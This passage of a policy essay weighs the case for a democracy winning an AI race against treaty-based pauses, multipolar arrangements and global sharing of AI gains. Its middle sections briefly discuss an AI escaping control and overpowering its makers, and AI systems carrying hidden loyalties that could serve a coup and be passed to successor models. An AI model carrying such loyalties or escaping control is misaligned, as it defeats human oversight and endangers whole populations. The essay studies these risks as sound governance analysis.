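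Advocates reply that neither side can afford to stop. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would simply carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them otherwise. Katzke and Futerman think this misdescribes the choice. Suppose a government values the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 10 | 0 |
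| Government races | 6 | 2 |

On these invented figures, the government does best to hold back if it is more than one-third sure that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 6, the government would have to be two-thirds sure. If winning alone were worth 12, it would do best to race no matter what its rival did, which is the better-known prisoner's dilemma.

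Everything therefore depends on whether a government would rather win alone than have nobody win. Katzke and Futerman think it would not, given the dangers a winner would face. But they assume governments care most about survival. A government that wants dominance for its own sake, or believes its dominance would be good for the world, would value winning more. The more Americans believe in the benefits of a democratic victory, the harder they will find it to hold back, and the less reason Chinese leaders will have to trust them.

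Fear alone can also lead a country to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders think both outcomes are equally bad, they will build it. If inspections cut the chance of China building it to 5%, they will not.

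Aschenbrenner doubts that inspections could secure a treaty on superintelligence. In the 1980s the superpowers could agree to cut their nuclear weapons because each would still have thousands, so neither would gain much by cheating. With superintelligence, cheating could be decisive if it gave one country a lead of even a few months. Katzke and Futerman reply that a treaty does not need perfect inspections when both sides fear the race, and that the largest data centres are hard to hide. They accept that hiding would become easier if developers learned to train superintelligence with far fewer chips or across many sites.

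Neither side has settled the matter. Aschenbrenner is right that a leader who felt sure of controlling the result would be tempted to cheat on a treaty. But he recommends a course that makes such a treaty harder to reach, and he cites that difficulty as a reason to take that course.

### What the attempt could cost

The first danger Katzke and Futerman describe is war, because a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. The rival would have less reason to attack if it could steal the leader's research, but then the leader would lose its lead. The rival would also have less reason if it still hoped to win, but that is likely only in a close race. Aschenbrenner wants a lead long enough to allow a pause for safety, but a lead that long would alarm a rival most. He would reassure China with his promise of non-interference, which China would have to believe just as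 it was losing the means to enforce it.

Even if the leader avoided war, it could lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to be militarily decisive should think loss of control both more harmful and more likely. An AI system strong enough to defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's if it escaped control. To be decisive, it would also have to improve much faster than every rival system, which would leave its makers little time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

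The third danger is that the people who controlled the system would use it against their own country. Katzke and Futerman treat the three dangers as barriers a country has to clear one after another. A country with an 80% chance of clearing each would have about a 51% chance of clearing all three.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare several courses the world might take. They rate a national American project to control AI development as a high risk for war, loss of control and locking in a bad regime, but a low risk for misuse by terrorists. They rate an internationally agreed halt as a medium risk for lock-in and a low risk for the other three. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards loss of control as the default outcome, so people who expect AI to be controllable will give their ratings less weight.

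Outsiders have more reason than Americans to object to these risks, because they would share the harm from a war or an uncontrolled AI but gain less if the United States achieved dominance. Kenyans, for example, would still be subject to a dominant foreign state, though a kinder one than an autocracy.

### Would the winner still be a democracy?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group might use advanced AI to seize a state with few helpers. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who helped build such systems could give them a hidden loyalty, which the systems might pass on to other AI they helped train. Or a few people in a company or agency could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's and use it for the planning, persuasion and hacking that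 a coup requires.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent experts inspect them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most capable ones. A race would make all of this harder. Aschenbrenner wants the laboratories locked down so that China cannot steal their secrets, but fewer people could then notice if something was wrong. Katzke and Futerman add that a project built quickly and in secret could not consult the public about who should control the result.

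Amodei also fears a "surprise seizure of power" inside a democracy. He wants autonomous weapons, and any AI that directs them, to answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders. The rule is sensible, but the weapons would have to recognise a valid court order and obey it even if the president objected. Nobody has yet shown how to build AI that would do so reliably.

The risk of a coup in a dominant democracy is not by itself a reason to prefer an autocracy. Suppose a victorious democracy had a 30% chance of falling to a dictator. Outsiders would still have a 70% chance of living under a dominant democracy, compared with hardly any chance if China won. Autocracies sometimes become democracies, as Taiwan and South Korea did from the late 1980s, but rulers with robot police would be under less pressure to allow it.

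The premise that the dominant country would remain a democracy is harder to defend over a longer period. Most Black Americans in the South could not vote until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, so the United States has had something close to universal suffrage for only about sixty years, which is a short record for a forecast that covers centuries.

### Would an autocracy be worse for outsiders?

Most of Aschenbrenner's evidence against the Communist Party concerns people under Chinese rule, and Amodei says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. A government's conduct at home is only a rough guide to its conduct abroad. Britain and France had elected parliaments while they ruled colonial empires. China last fought a large-scale war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam, and the United States has fought several since. But China has faced a stronger navy across the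 Pacific throughout that time, so its record is not evidence of what it would do without one.

The Chinese government makes a case against American dominance. In *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), the foreign ministry lists American wars, US-backed coups and US sanctions, and accuses the United States of using its lead in technology to hold other countries back. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published the same year, says every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or social system, and opposes exclusive groups based on ideology. A coalition of democracies that denied chips to everyone else would be such a group. From this point of view, Americans are asking the rest of the world to trust them with unlimited power because they elect their leaders.

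Much of this is true, and the United States has undermined other democracies. It helped overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953 and Guatemala's elected president in 1954. In Current Affairs, a critic of Amodei's January essay thinks he divides the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies. The critic accuses the US president, whose armed forces would receive this AI, of having just invaded one country and of trying to starve another.

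But China's argument supports equality among states better than it supports China. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea had no legal basis, and China refused to accept the ruling. An equal right to AI for every "social system" would also protect governments rather than the people who live under them, so Uyghurs would gain nothing from it.

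On balance, outsiders probably have more to fear from a dominant China than from a dominant United States. American journalists, judges and voters can object when their government mistreats foreigners, and sometimes they win. In China, the Communist Party can silence almost anyone who tries. The United States is therefore more likely to stop an abuse once it has begun, but this difference would shrink if American institutions weakened.

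### Whom the winner would answer to

Aschenbrenner trusts democracy because it corrects mistakes, which voters do by removing leaders whose policies hurt them. Voters notice high prices and dead soldiers quickly, but they may never hear about a policy that ruins a foreign country, and may approve of it if they do. In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a survey in which Americans considered an imaginary war with Iran. About 60% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion in which 20,000 Americans might die. People may answer differently in a real war, and there is no comparable survey from China, but the result is a reason not to rely on a foreign electorate for protection.

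The limits Amodei wants to place on democracies also mainly protect their own citizens. His two absolute bans are on surveillance and propaganda at home. He does want an international taboo on the worst uses of AI and suggests some might count as crimes against humanity. But he supports giving democracies' intelligence services AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

Amodei and Aschenbrenner want incompatible things here. Aschenbrenner would promise autocracies that the winner will leave them alone. Amodei's coalition would contain them and limit how they use AI against their own people, and he considers the view that autocracy may be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that measures democracy, estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024, counting India as one. For them, a promise of non-interference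 could mean lasting rule by dictators equipped with AI. Interference might free them or might bring a war. Advocates of a democratic victory who promised to free them could not also reassure their governments, including Beijing, which would have every reason to resist the coalition while they still could.

### What people in other countries think

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. It surveyed about 28,000 adults outside the United States. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. A little over half trusted their own government.

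These answers support one part of the democratic-victory argument, since more people trusted the United States than China. But in the median country, neither had the trust of a majority. The European Union was trusted most, perhaps because it has no prospect of dominating anyone with AI. At least fifteen of the 24 other countries are American treaty allies, so the sample probably overstates trust in the United States. Trusting a country to regulate AI is also very different from wanting it to have power that nobody can resist.

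A broader survey from April 2025 ranked the countries in a different order. The Democracy Perception Index, from the Alliance of Democracies Foundation, surveyed more than 110,000 people in 100 countries and scored each country by subtracting the share of negative views from the share of positive ones. The United States scored −5, down from +22 a year earlier, and China scored +14. Respondents were judging the countries overall, not their AI policies, and they answered shortly after Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country. Even so, public opinion that can shift by 27 points in a year is a poor basis for a permanent arrangement.

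### Better is not the same as acceptable

An outsider who had to choose between American and Chinese dominance could reasonably choose American dominance and still object to it, just as a worker can prefer one of two bad employers and still want a union. American dominance would be acceptable only if the people under it had no serious complaint, or if nobody could have offered them anything better.

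The argument for accepting dominance by a democracy is strongest if the only alternative is dominance by an autocracy. If China were months from a decisive advantage and would accept no agreement, an outsider might be right to help the United States gain that advantage first. The United States would then have an excuse for gaining power over everyone, though the objection to living at a foreign government's discretion would remain. The excuse depends on the emergency being real, and American leaders would judge that themselves, using intelligence that nobody else could check.

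This justification for a democracy's dominance would also no longer hold once the autocracy was not a serious competitor. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. In August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which was also nowhere near having one.

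If a democracy won the AI race to stop an autocracy from winning, the original reason for its dominance would be gone once the autocracy could no longer win. The democracy could say that another autocracy might appear one day. Because that will always be true, it would be claiming a permanent right to overpower everyone, including democracies such as Japan and Brazil that had never threatened it.

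## Is a world with several AI powers better than a world with one?

Whichever country led it, a world with one dominant power would have no great-power wars, and that power could stop everyone else from building dangerous technology. In a world with several powers, a bad government would harm fewer people, and those people might learn from neighbouring countries or move to them. Which is better depends heavily on how likely rival powers are to ruin each other, which nobody can estimate well. Some arrangements in between might keep the peace without leaving everyone at the mercy of a single state.

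### What one power could prevent

A dominant power could end a trust dilemma between two rivals by forbidding the weapon that both would otherwise build. Bostrom sees the ability to solve such problems as the one property all singletons share, and he notes that arms races are expensive even when no war follows. Rivals might also race to colonise space and, according to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, use up the resources they were racing for.

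Competition can also push governments into choices that none of them wants. A country that lets AI command its army may react faster than one whose officers approve every decision. If the faster army wins, other countries will copy it, and eventually AI may command every army. A dominant state would not face this pressure and could keep its officers in charge.

These benefits arrive only once a state is dominant, and the race for dominance could end in war or, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns, with the AI itself as the single power. Even if a dominant state were secure, its leaders might keep building dangerous systems for profit, and nobody could make them stop. One government over a large territory doesn't guarantee peace there either. The Taiping civil war in China, from 1850 to 1864, probably killed at least twenty million people, more than any war between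 states in that century.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for some kind of central control concerns future inventions. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck, and an invention cannot be undone once it is made.

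Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through metal between two sheets of glass. In that world, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the method secret for long, because persuading his colleagues not to publish would have meant telling them why. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, about 8,300 people alive today would want to.

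The argument has four steps:

1. If technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions.
2. Under present conditions, states cannot reliably stop every small group within their borders, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
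3. Stopping all research is unrealistic, and no government could change the mind of every such person.
4. General protection therefore requires near-perfect policing within states and an authority that can make states cooperate.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he does not claim that it contains one.

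How much a dominant power would help depends on the danger. If anyone could make a terrible weapon, every country would have to police its people almost perfectly. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 99% chance of preventing every attack in a given year, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only 14%. A dominant power could force the countries with the weakest policing to do better. Bostrom describes how such policing might work, with everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while AI watches for suspicious movements. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output.

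Other dangers come from governments. A technology that made a surprise nuclear attack safe for the attacker would give each side a reason to strike first. A dominant power could disarm both sides, whereas policing citizens would not help. It could also force every country to cut emissions if global warming were much worse than it is. Dominance would be least useful against a technology that everybody wrongly believed to be safe, because even governments that cooperated perfectly would go ahead with it.

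Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a superpower able to impose safety measures on everyone in an emergency would be enough. But so would a treaty organisation with the same ability. The argument supports firm global control over a few technologies, which is much less than one state's dominance over the rest. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits of even this control would outweigh its harms, which include helping despots survive. He considers mass surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous invention appears, as a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out, though critics sometimes read him as calling for it now.

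The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses the name Friendly World Hypothesis for the opposite view, that it is extremely unlikely any invention will make ruin nearly inevitable, even if governments stay as weak as they are. He held this view for most of his life but now has doubts. To show how a civilisation could be wrong about it, he imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where nobody has ever seen a fire. Once its inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them could light the sand and burn everything. Our own safe past is similarly weak evidence about inventions we don't yet understand.

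Waiting for clear evidence is also dangerous. The superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war could destroy them and still did not abolish their weapons, so Bostrom doubts that countries would agree in time once a black ball appeared. A surveillance system could also take years to build. But if one were kept ready for an emergency, a tyrant could use it too, a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Under a dominant state, people in other countries would have the most to fear, since they could not vote out whoever controlled it.

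### Pausing after one side has won

A proposal from 2026 would use one side's victory to stop AI from becoming more capable. Its author thinks one country or coalition will probably gain a monopoly on military force within our lifetime, because otherwise hostile powers would have to keep building better AI and pointing weapons at each other forever, with none getting far enough ahead to disarm the rest. The author finds the prospect of a monopoly alarming and would rather countries agreed on a pause much sooner. But a winner with no rivals would no longer have its main excuse for developing AI quickly.

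The winner could stop at AI about as capable as very talented people and run a great many copies of it. These would have the narrow task of keeping the peace and preventing anyone from building superintelligence or other terrible weapons. Ideally, other countries would keep their sovereignty in everything else. The pause might last a century, with rules set in advance for ending it. For instance, the first ship to colonise another star might leave after 200 years unless 80% of people voted against it.

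The proposal is most convincing about how much people would have to trust the AI. An AI that only guards the peace needs to follow a few rules reliably, whereas one that designs its own successors needs good enough judgement to pass on the right aims each time, through changes that humans may not understand. It makes sense to let an AI do the easier task and put off the harder one.

Even so, the guards would need a lot of power. By the proposal's own account, the arrangement would be stable only if no government could switch them off. So people would hand over their armies to AI to avoid building an AI too powerful to control. If the guards' aims changed slowly over the century, it might be too late to do anything about it.

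The pause might also never end. Rulers who cared mainly about staying in power would have no reason to allow anything that might threaten their position. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* adds that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, AI could improve almost overnight once the pause ends, so society may keep extending it. The winner could reduce this danger by also limiting chip production.

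Or the pause might never begin. The people in charge would have become rich and powerful, and just won a war or a race, by making AI more capable. People in other countries would have no way to make them stop.

Several powers could also pause work on superintelligence together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, depending mainly on how bad they think it would be to lose control of superintelligence. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares such an agreement to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. A dominant state would also pause only if its leaders believed superintelligence was dangerous. If the leaders of every major power believed this, they could try to agree on a pause without anyone becoming dominant, though they would still have to check that nobody was cheating. A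 single dominant power would have no rivals to check, but everyone else would have to trust it.

### What several powers make possible

Davidson, in a post for Forethought, lists reasons for and against keeping middle powers strong after superintelligence arrives. He lives in Britain and says this biases him. His first reason for keeping them strong is that if the United States became dominant and its political system then failed, the whole world would suffer. He thinks many middle-power democracies look sturdier than the American one. They would also want America to remain a democracy, because they would expect it to be a better ally that way. And they could press both America and China to slow down reckless AI development.

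Several powers can also try different ways of governing. In 1893 New Zealand became the first country to let women vote in national elections, and campaigners elsewhere could point to a place where it worked. Switzerland followed only in 1971. If a single government had ruled the whole world in 1893, it would almost certainly have refused women the vote. People today are probably making moral mistakes too, and those mistakes are easier to notice if some country does things differently. A good singleton might allow such variety, as Bostrom suggests, but it would choose which experiments to permit.

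Countries also copy each other for worse reasons, such as military advantage. After Prussia's conscript army defeated France in 1871, France adopted a similar system. Competition spreads whatever helps a state win, which may include handing decisions to AI.

People can escape a bad government if there is somewhere else to go. About three million left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop losing so many workers. But refugees also need a country that will take them. In 1938 delegates from 32 countries met at Évian to discuss Jews fleeing Nazi rule, and almost none of their governments agreed to admit more.

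Davidson thinks that powers bargaining with each other, for example over resources in space, tend to appeal to principles the others can accept, so their agreements may reflect their better values. This is plausible, but the principles only have to satisfy the powers that take part. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, where no African state took part, the powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory while promising to protect Africans' welfare and help end slavery. Five AI powers could likewise appeal to good principles while dividing up the solar system and leaving most of humanity with nothing.

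His reasons against having several AI powers are that they are more likely to fight, more likely to race each other and less able to keep everyone from making biological weapons. Warning middle powers about superintelligence might also make it arrive sooner.

### One ruler or five

Suppose a single power has a 60% chance of governing the whole world well. Now suppose five powers each govern a fifth of the world, each with an independent 60% chance of governing well. In both cases, 60% of the world is well governed on average. But the chance that no part of the world is well governed falls from 40% with one power to about 1% (0.4⁵) with five.

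The chance of the best outcome, good government everywhere, also falls from 60% to 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a global disaster should therefore prefer five powers, while someone who thinks one cruel government would ruin the whole outcome should prefer a single power. Someone who did not know where she would live and could not move would have a 60% chance of a good government either way.

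Different assumptions would change these results. In the table, a ruinous war is assumed to leave no good government anywhere. A shared cause means that all five powers turn out well or badly together, with the same 60% chance.

| Case | Average share of people with good government | Chance that nobody has it |
|---|---|---|
| One power | 60% | 40% |
| Five independent powers | 60% | 1% |
| Five powers, 10% risk of a ruinous war | 54% | 11% |
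| Five powers, 50% chance that a shared cause decides for all | 60% | 21% |
| Five powers, a quarter of badly governed people can move to a good country | 70% | 1% |

Any risk of war makes the average outcome worse under five powers than under one, unless migration or something else makes up for it. If a quarter of badly governed people could move, five powers would still have the better average as long as the risk of a ruinous war was below 14%. But only about 4% of the world's people now live outside the country where they were born, and if only 4% of badly governed people could move, that limit would fall to about 2.5%. Someone who cares only about preserving good government somewhere should prefer five powers unless the risk of war exceeds 39%.

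A serious worry with AI is that five separate powers could all fail for the same reason, so they would not provide five independent chances of a good outcome. If all five governments relied on the same company's models, a hidden flaw could corrupt them all at once. They might also copy each other's surveillance methods.

The example also assumes that each power stays good or bad forever. Suppose instead that bad governments had a 20% chance of reforming each decade, and good ones a 10% chance of going bad. In the long run, about two thirds of governments would be good, however many were good at the start. A single power with the same chances would also be good about two thirds of the time. So the number of powers matters less than whether bad government can end. Having several powers helps because the example of neighbours and competition with them make reform more likely, and a permanently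 dominant state could lack both.

The assumption that all the powers have the same 60% chance may be wrong in either direction. A ruler nobody can oppose may behave worse, but governments that fear their neighbours often become harsher at home.

### Between one and many

A balance between several powers might not last. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that humanity will eventually form a singleton, partly because people have moved from small bands to cities, states and international organisations. The recent record is less clear, since the United Nations had 51 member states in 1945 and has 193 now. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a rough guess of two-thirds for the chance that the leading AI project will seek dominance for one country. It gives such an attempt a one-in-four chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, compared with three in four for an attempt at a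 multipolar outcome. Together these guesses imply about a 17% chance of a unipolar world, 25% of a multipolar one and 58% of catastrophe.

These are one person's guesses, and "multipolar" includes outcomes that Bostrom would call a singleton. In one, the states with nuclear weapons put all frontier AI development into a single complex under joint inspection and build a superintelligence there that serves all their governments. This might prevent a war between them, but countries without nuclear weapons would have no more say than under one dominant state.

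Two powers that can deter each other would be closer to the present world. On the figures above, the chance that both govern badly is 16%, and other countries can turn from one to the other for help. This partly answers the objection that they would have nowhere to go, but the danger of war and racing remains. The two powers might also agree to let each other control half the world.

A coalition could run a single project and still have some internal checks. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) considers what follows if the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. According to Forethought's summary, this possibility makes it more desirable for a coalition of democracies to build AGI under explicitly temporary rules. Countries outside the coalition should get large benefits and credible assurances that they will keep their sovereignty.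 In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill argues that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but several are unlikely to all do so.

How much a coalition protects people depends on its voting rules. Suppose it has five members, each with an independent 60% chance of staying decent. If a majority decides, the chance of a decent majority is 68%. If any member can block an abuse, there is a 99% chance that at least one decent member remains to do so, but a single bad member could also block something useful. If one member owns the data centres and can ignore the vote, only that member's decency matters, and the chance is 60%. People outside the coalition would have no vote under any of these rules.

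An international project open to more countries would answer some of those countries' complaints about having no say. One model is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with a majority of the votes and accepted a smaller share in the early 1970s. Forethought describes this model as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a science project. But a satellite network gave its largest owner much less reason to keep control than superintelligence would. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* also warns that such a project could be more bureaucratic, make worse decisions and concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies. If it were the only project in the world, it would still be a single point of failure.

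The arrangement that gives up least is a body with a monopoly of force that leaves everything else to individual countries. Bostrom's singleton could be this limited, perhaps so unobtrusive that people would hardly notice it. It would prevent wars and stop anyone from building a few very dangerous technologies. Countries could still choose their own laws, experiment and admit one another's emigrants. This would answer most of the objections about variety, moral error and exit, but not the republican objection to unchecked power, because a body strong enough to disarm every country could also begin to govern them.

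Several independent parties could share control of this body, and it could act only when all of them agreed. That would make it harder to misuse, but any one of them could then block punishment of itself or an ally. The American and Soviet dispute over vetoes in the Baruch Plan was about the same problem.

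## What share of the gains from AI is owed to people in other countries?

Under nearly every theory of global justice, people in other countries are owed some of the gains from AI. The amount varies by theory, from just enough to end extreme poverty to an equal share of everything. But a dominant state could pay even an equal share and still keep everyone else dependent on it, because people can be rich without having any power over the AI that produced their wealth.

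To compare the theories, suppose AI adds $100 trillion a year to American output, somewhat less than the whole world produces now. If Americans kept it all, they would have about $286,000 each. If everyone alive got the same amount, it would be about $12,000 each, and $96 trillion would go abroad.

### Equal concern for everyone

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that inequality within a country is fair only if it benefits the worst off. Charles Beitz replied later in the decade that trade and investment had joined all countries in a single system of cooperation, so the same rule should apply to the whole world.

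Beitz's rule would allow Americans to keep more than others if this encouraged them to build AI that left the world's poorest people better off. Suppose a 50% levy for people abroad reduced the yearly gain from $100 trillion to $80 trillion, while a 90% levy reduced it to $30 trillion. The lower levy would raise $40 trillion and the higher one only $27 trillion, so the poorest would do better under the lower one.

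Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries owe the poor something because they are harming them. Under current rules, for example, whoever seizes power in a country can sell its oil abroad, and the buyers legally own the oil. This encourages coups and finances dictators. Critics answer that bad government at home causes most poverty, and that the same global economy helped hundreds of millions of Chinese people escape it. Pogge replies by comparing poor countries to pupils with a bad teacher. Some learn more than others, but all would learn more from a better one. On his view, a dominant state that wrote the rules for AI would owe more than rich countries do now, because it would be more responsible for the results.

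Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, defend the claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of their arguments, which requires no theory about trade, is that nobody chooses where to be born, yet a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a rich country. Another relies only on the principle that people should do a great deal of good when it requires little sacrifice. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than a century to protect their business, which a person can think was wrong without believing in equality. Volvo, by contrast, let every carmaker use its 1959 three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

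The main objection to equal concern is that people may put their fellow citizens first, as parents put their own children first. A parent may spend her own money on her child, but if she is dividing an inheritance among several families, she may not give her child more than the child's share. The objection therefore works only if the gains from AI already belong to Americans, which is the point in dispute.

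### A duty that ends when people have enough

Rawls himself rejected Beitz's proposal. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he held that richer peoples must help poor societies only until those societies can run decent institutions of their own. He imagined two equally wealthy countries, one of which industrialises and saves while the other prefers a quieter rural life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax it to benefit the second.

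This duty would cost a dominant state very little. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them the full $3 a day, rather than just what they lack, would cost about $900 billion a year, or less than 1% of the gain in the example. Helping their countries build courts and schools would cost more, but still far less than equal shares would.

Rawls's example depends on the second country having had a choice. A familiar objection is that the grandchildren of the people who chose the quiet life didn't choose it themselves. This objection is stronger if a dominant state stops other countries from building frontier AI, because then nobody in those countries chose to be poorer.

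Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel offer other reasons why stronger duties might apply only among fellow citizens. Blake argues that a state owes its own citizens more because it coerces them. Its courts and tax collectors decide what citizens may own, and he thinks it can justify this to them only if it cares how unequal they are. Nagel adds that a state acts in its citizens' name and expects them to accept its laws as their own. He thinks we owe foreigners in danger of starvation some basic help, but not a fair share.

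National dominance would weaken both Blake's and Nagel's arguments. A state that forbade everyone else to train frontier AI would be coercing foreigners, so by Blake's reasoning it would have to justify at least that rule to them. Nagel could reply that the state was only threatening foreigners, not claiming to act for them. But that would mean a state could reduce what it owes people by ruling them through fear alone, which is a good reason to doubt his theory.

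### Payment for what they contributed

No country makes AI by itself. Companies train models on text from around the world and run them on chips that Taiwanese factories make with Dutch machines. Workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that the training data took centuries of human effort to produce, so sharing the profits would partly repay the people who produced it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh extend this argument to science as a whole, including the logic of Leibniz and Boole on which computers depend.

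A company could answer that it has already paid for most of this, since miners received wages and the Dutch received the price they asked. On a view associated with Robert Nozick, nobody has to pay for the rest, because people cannot give out benefits freely and later demand payment. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies collected this knowledge on an industrial scale to make money, rather than passively receiving it. A separate objection is that paying a low wage does little to show the wage was fair if the worker had no better offer.

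A more serious difficulty is that payment by contribution would give most to people who are already well off. Engineers in Taiwan have contributed a great deal to AI, while a farmer in Niger without internet access has contributed almost nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recommend sharing widely because nobody can measure each person's part. Their recommendation is a sensible way to run a scheme, but it does not show that the farmer contributed. If outsiders' unpaid contributions were worth a tenth of the gain, outsiders would be owed $10 trillion a year, or about $1,250 each if they shared it equally.

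### Rent for what nobody made

Thomas Paine wrote in 1797 that the earth in its natural state belongs to everyone, so landowners owe the rest of humanity a rent. Similarly, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil since 1982. By Paine's reasoning, a farmer in Niger would have as good a claim to such a rent as anyone else.

The objection is that very little of AI's value comes from nature. Sand is nearly worthless until somebody turns it into a chip. If raw materials accounted for 2% of the gain in the example, an equal share would be only about $240 a year. The reply is that this percentage could rise sharply. If AI and robots made labour cheap, land and energy would be among the few things still scarce, and a country that captured most of the sun's energy would be using an enormous amount of something nobody made.

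Governments have already accepted the principle in one place, the deep seabed, whose minerals the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the common heritage of mankind. The United States has never joined the convention, and neither it nor China has joined the 1979 agreement that applies the same principle to the moon.

### Compensation for danger

A race to superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions the argument that everyone should share the benefits of AI because everyone bears some of the risk. The usual reply is that people impose risks on strangers all the time, for instance by flying planes over their houses. But most people gain something from aviation and can vote on how their government regulates it, whereas people outside the country building AI might gain little from it and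 have no vote on how it is regulated there.

Payment is a poor remedy for this risk, however. American transport regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, which implies $130,000 for avoiding a 1% chance of death. On that basis, if a race to superintelligence had a 1% chance of killing everyone, people outside the United States would be owed about $1,000 trillion, or ten years of the entire gain from AI. Using lower values for people with lower incomes would reduce the total, but a Kenyan would then be owed less than an American for the same risk. The argument from risk therefore gives stronger support for letting outsiders have a say before anyone takes the risk than for any particular payment afterwards.

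### What a ten-year delay would cost

How much people in other countries gain also depends on when AI reaches them. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models what would happen if AI transformed the leading economies ten years before developing ones. According to the accompanying essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, the delay would leave average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been.

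The model treats an economy as a long list of tasks, each of which either people or machines do. Output is

Y = (K / f)ᶠ × (L / (1 − f))¹⁻ᶠ

where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers and f the share of tasks that machines do. As machines get cheaper, f rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Growth rises too, since machines can multiply faster than workers. Latham-Proença assumes that the leading economies, including China, take 15 years to automate fully and then grow by 18% a year, a figure he takes from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

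Poorer countries automate later because their workers earn less. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not if it replaces one in Malawi who costs $2,000. The delay is

lag = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If costs halve every three years and machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour, the lag is about ten years. Latham-Proença notes that the internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones, but the gap in how intensively countries use new technologies has widened, so he considers ten years a cautious guess.

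By the time developing countries have automated fully, they have missed ten years of the extra growth. If this extra growth is b a year and the lag is D years, their income is roughly e⁻ᵇᴰ times what it would have been without the lag. The table shows how much this fraction depends on b.

| Extra growth after full automation | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 percentage points a year | 45% | 20% | 4% |
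| 3 points | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 0.5 points | 98% | 95% | 90% |

The main scenario is the middle figure in the first row. Many economists would choose something closer to the last row. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) puts the largest boost to annual growth at 0.2 percentage points, in 2032. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point by 2030, alongside a substantial and an extreme one. These forecasts don't assume full automation, so they don't refute the model, but they show how much its results depend on that assumption.

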